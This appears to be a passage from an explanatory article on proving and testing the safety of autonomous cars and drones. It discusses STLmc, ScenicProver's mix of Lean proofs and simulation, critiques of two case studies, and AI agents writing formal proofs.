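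A simulator can include ice, cameras, traffic and a complete driving program without anyone having to write them in a form that a prover can analyse, but each run covers only one combination of them. By contrast, some provers replace the continuous world with a finite set of states. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that such a model is faithful, and the number of states can also grow explosively.

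Proofs can also cover unlimited time, whereas every simulation has to stop. Komendantskaya, a computer scientist who works on verifying machine learning, describes a proof that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe forever. The proof was checked with Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the device.

### STLmc and correctness up to stated bounds

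In *STLmc*, Yu, Lee and Bae present a tool that proves STL requirements within limits chosen by the user. The system has to be a hybrid automaton, a model with a set of modes, differential equations for each mode, and rules for switching between them. One of their examples has two connected rooms, each with a heater. The modes are "both off", "only the first on" and "only the second on", and the equations describe how the temperatures change in each mode.

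The user sets a time limit $\tau$, a limit $N$ on the number of changes, and a robustness threshold $\varepsilon$. A change is either a switch of mode or a moment at which part of the requirement becomes true or false. STLmc then works as follows:

1. It makes the requirement stricter by $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 0.5, "at least 14 degrees" becomes "at least 14.5 degrees".
2. It writes down the conditions that a run would have to meet to break the stricter requirement with one change, then two, and so on up to $N$.
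3. It passes these conditions to a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy them all.
4. If the model has differential equations that are hard to solve, STLmc first leaves them out and lists the possible sequences of events. It then checks whether the equations allow each sequence.

If the solver finds no such run, every trajectory $\sigma$ within the limits satisfies

$$\rho(\varphi,\sigma,0) \ge \varepsilon$$

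One requirement for the heated rooms was that the second room cools to 19 degrees or less within the first 15 seconds, and that the first room stays at 14 degrees or more until then. The model has two temperatures and three modes, and both rooms start at 18 to 22 degrees. STLmc proved the requirement with a threshold of 0.5, for runs of 25 seconds with at most five changes. Even for a model this small, it had to check 3,580 sequences, which took nearly 14 minutes on 25 processor cores.

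The proof covers only runs with at most five changes. A temperature that wavers around 19 degrees can use up all five without either heater switching.

STLmc reports any run whose robustness is at or below the threshold $\varepsilon$ as a counterexample, so a counterexample may still satisfy the original requirement by a small margin. In return, a successful proof tolerates small errors in the model. By the margin theorem described earlier, the real rooms also meet the requirement if their temperatures always stay within less than 0.5 degrees of some run that the proof covers. An engineer can check this condition for particular situations by measuring the temperatures.

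### Why cameras and large networks resist proof

A formal proof requires a description of how the state of the world determines the sensor readings. For a laser scanner in a room with flat walls, this is ordinary geometry. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2019 proof for a simulated drone with such a scanner and a neural controller. The proof assumed two-dimensional flight and linear equations of motion. A camera image also depends on textures, shadows, dirt on the lens and the weather, and nobody has equations that cover all of these for a public road.

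The network that reads the image is another obstacle. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, name the size and complexity of perception networks as a main difficulty, along with changing conditions that are hard to quantify. Provers for neural networks can generally handle only networks of modest size. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* attributes this limit partly to the memory the provers need, and proposes splitting the network into parts that a prover can handle separately. Splitting the network helps with its size but doesn't supply the missing description of the camera.

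Watson and colleagues group the existing solutions into three types. Some researchers model the sensor, mathematically or with another learned network, and verify the perception network on the images this model can produce. Others write a contract that the perception system must meet, and prove that the rest of the system is safe if it does. A third group replaces the perception system with a table of how often it makes each kind of mistake. The second approach does not show whether the perception system meets its contract, which a tester can investigate by simulation.

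### Contracts, proofs and tests in ScenicProver

ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, combines contracts with simulation. The user divides the system into components and gives each one a contract consisting of an assumption and a guarantee. For example, if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, the radar measures its distance to within 0.1 metres. A run in which the assumption is false counts as meeting the contract, whatever the component does.

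The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract, and turns each into a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds:

- For a test, it draws random scenes from a Scenic program, simulates them and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound.
- For a proof, the bound is 1 if the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, and 0 otherwise. A probability can't be below 0, so a failed proof provides no information.
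- For an assumption, the user enters a probability and a confidence level, and the tool takes them on trust.

If the system needs two contracts to hold together, with lower bounds $p_1$ and $p_2$, the tool uses

$$p = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

because in the worst case the two never fail in the same run, so their failure probabilities add up. This gets expensive in systems with many uncertain parts. Ten components with a bound of 99 per cent each give only 90 per cent for the whole.

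The new rule, called weak merge, is for two contracts that apply in different conditions. If the first applies in conditions $A$ and the second covers everything else, then

$$p = p_1\,P(A) + p_2\,\big(1-P(A)\big)$$

When a proof makes $p_1$ equal to 1, ScenicProver still draws random scenes, but it counts every scene in $A$ as a pass and simulates only the others. This saves time only if the opening scene shows whether the proof applies, as it does when $A$ depends only on the weather and the width of a car.

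### The emergency brake

In the first case study, a car must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median of the three. The radar's assumed guarantee applies to cars at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's applies when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.

Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that when the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median of the three sensor readings is too, whatever the camera reports. A wildly wrong camera reading is either the highest or the lowest of the three, so the median comes from one of the other sensors. The proof covers about 35 per cent of scenes and needs no analysis of the camera. Another proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is too short, and a third shows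 that the contracts together guarantee that the car stays more than 5 metres away.

The table compares this argument with one that tests perception in all conditions, after 8 hours of simulation each.

| | Tests in all conditions | Proof for 35%, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs with a distance error above 0.1 metres | 220 | 197 |
| Scenes counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
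| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed lower bound for the brakes | 99% | 99% |
| Lower bound for the car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The bounds for the car have a confidence of 99.8 per cent, the product of the 99.9 per cent confidence levels for perception and for the brakes. Vin and colleagues report that the combined method reached a better bound in 15 minutes than the other method did in 8 hours.

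They describe the first column as testing the system as a whole, but the published breakdown shows that the simulations checked only the perception system. Both columns use the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes. A test of the whole car would count a run as a failure only if the car came within 5 metres of the one ahead, and many distance errors of more than 0.1 metres are probably harmless. Such a test might therefore have given a higher bound than either method.

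The two sets of runs also give inconsistent results. In the first, perception met its contract in 93.88 per cent of runs, but the lower bound calculated from the second, for the same contract and scenario, is 95.59 per cent. If the true rate were 95.59 per cent, a set of 3,594 runs would have at least as many failures as the first set did (220) less than once in 100,000 tries. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes exceed its assumed error even in good conditions, or the set-up may have changed between the two sets. Vin and colleagues don't comment on the difference. Simulating some of the scenes that the proof covers would help to explain it, because any distance error above 0.1 metres in those scenes would refute one of the sensor guarantees.

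### The drone, and what both studies assume

In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and tracking features on the ground. Proofs and assumptions cover the 53 per cent of scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind.

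After 8 hours, the combined method gave a lower bound of 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent for testing the whole drone, both at 99.9 per cent confidence. Neither method found a failure. The whole-drone test used 1,752 runs. The combined method used 1,738 and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes without simulating them, which accounts for the entire improvement. The upper bound on the failure rate was about 1 in 540 for the combined method and about 1 in 260 for the whole-drone test.

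Nobody has shown that the sensors in either study meet their guarantees. Vin and colleagues assume that manufacturers would provide and justify these guarantees. They also assume that the car's speedometer is exact, that its brakes work as stated with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and that the drone follows its commands closely enough in moderate wind. The braking proof also assumes that the car ahead never slows more sharply than the tested car can brake. The contract therefore gives no guarantee if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry, because it would then slow more sharply than that.

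Neither study uses a neural network. The car's simulated camera outputs the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's sensors work similarly. The studies show how to combine proofs with tests, but not how well a real perception network would perform. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality for future work.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Vin and colleagues spent a lot of time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand. They consider the drone about as complex, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote its proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each statement from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so the agent can't substitute an easier statement or get a faulty proof accepted. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that fabrication doesn't matter in AI-written proofs generally, because the checker rejects every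 invalid proof.

The same change is under way in ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where test programs call the libraries, and hold for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system.

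These proofs also depend on a model, but the model describes a machine built to follow written rules. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, and a chip that behaves differently is faulty. No such manual exists for wet roads, other drivers or the light at dusk. Lean can check that a car stays 5 metres away if full braking slows it at a stated rate, but not whether the brakes achieve that rate in the rain.

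Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification, the model and the assumptions become the bottleneck. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but the two case studies support it. The proofs for the drone took minutes, while the sensor guarantees they depend on still have no supporting evidence.

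When proofs take little effort, it is practical to prove more of a system and to repeat the proofs after every change. If engineers retrain the car's camera network, the proofs about the median and the controller remain valid, and only the perception tests need repeating. Engineers can then focus falsification on the assumptions behind the proofs. For example, they could search for a vehicle more than 1.8 metres wide whose distance the radar misjudges by more than 0.1 metres. That search needs only the radar and a few features of the scene, so it should take far fewer simulations than a search for a crash. It can also use recordings from a real radar.
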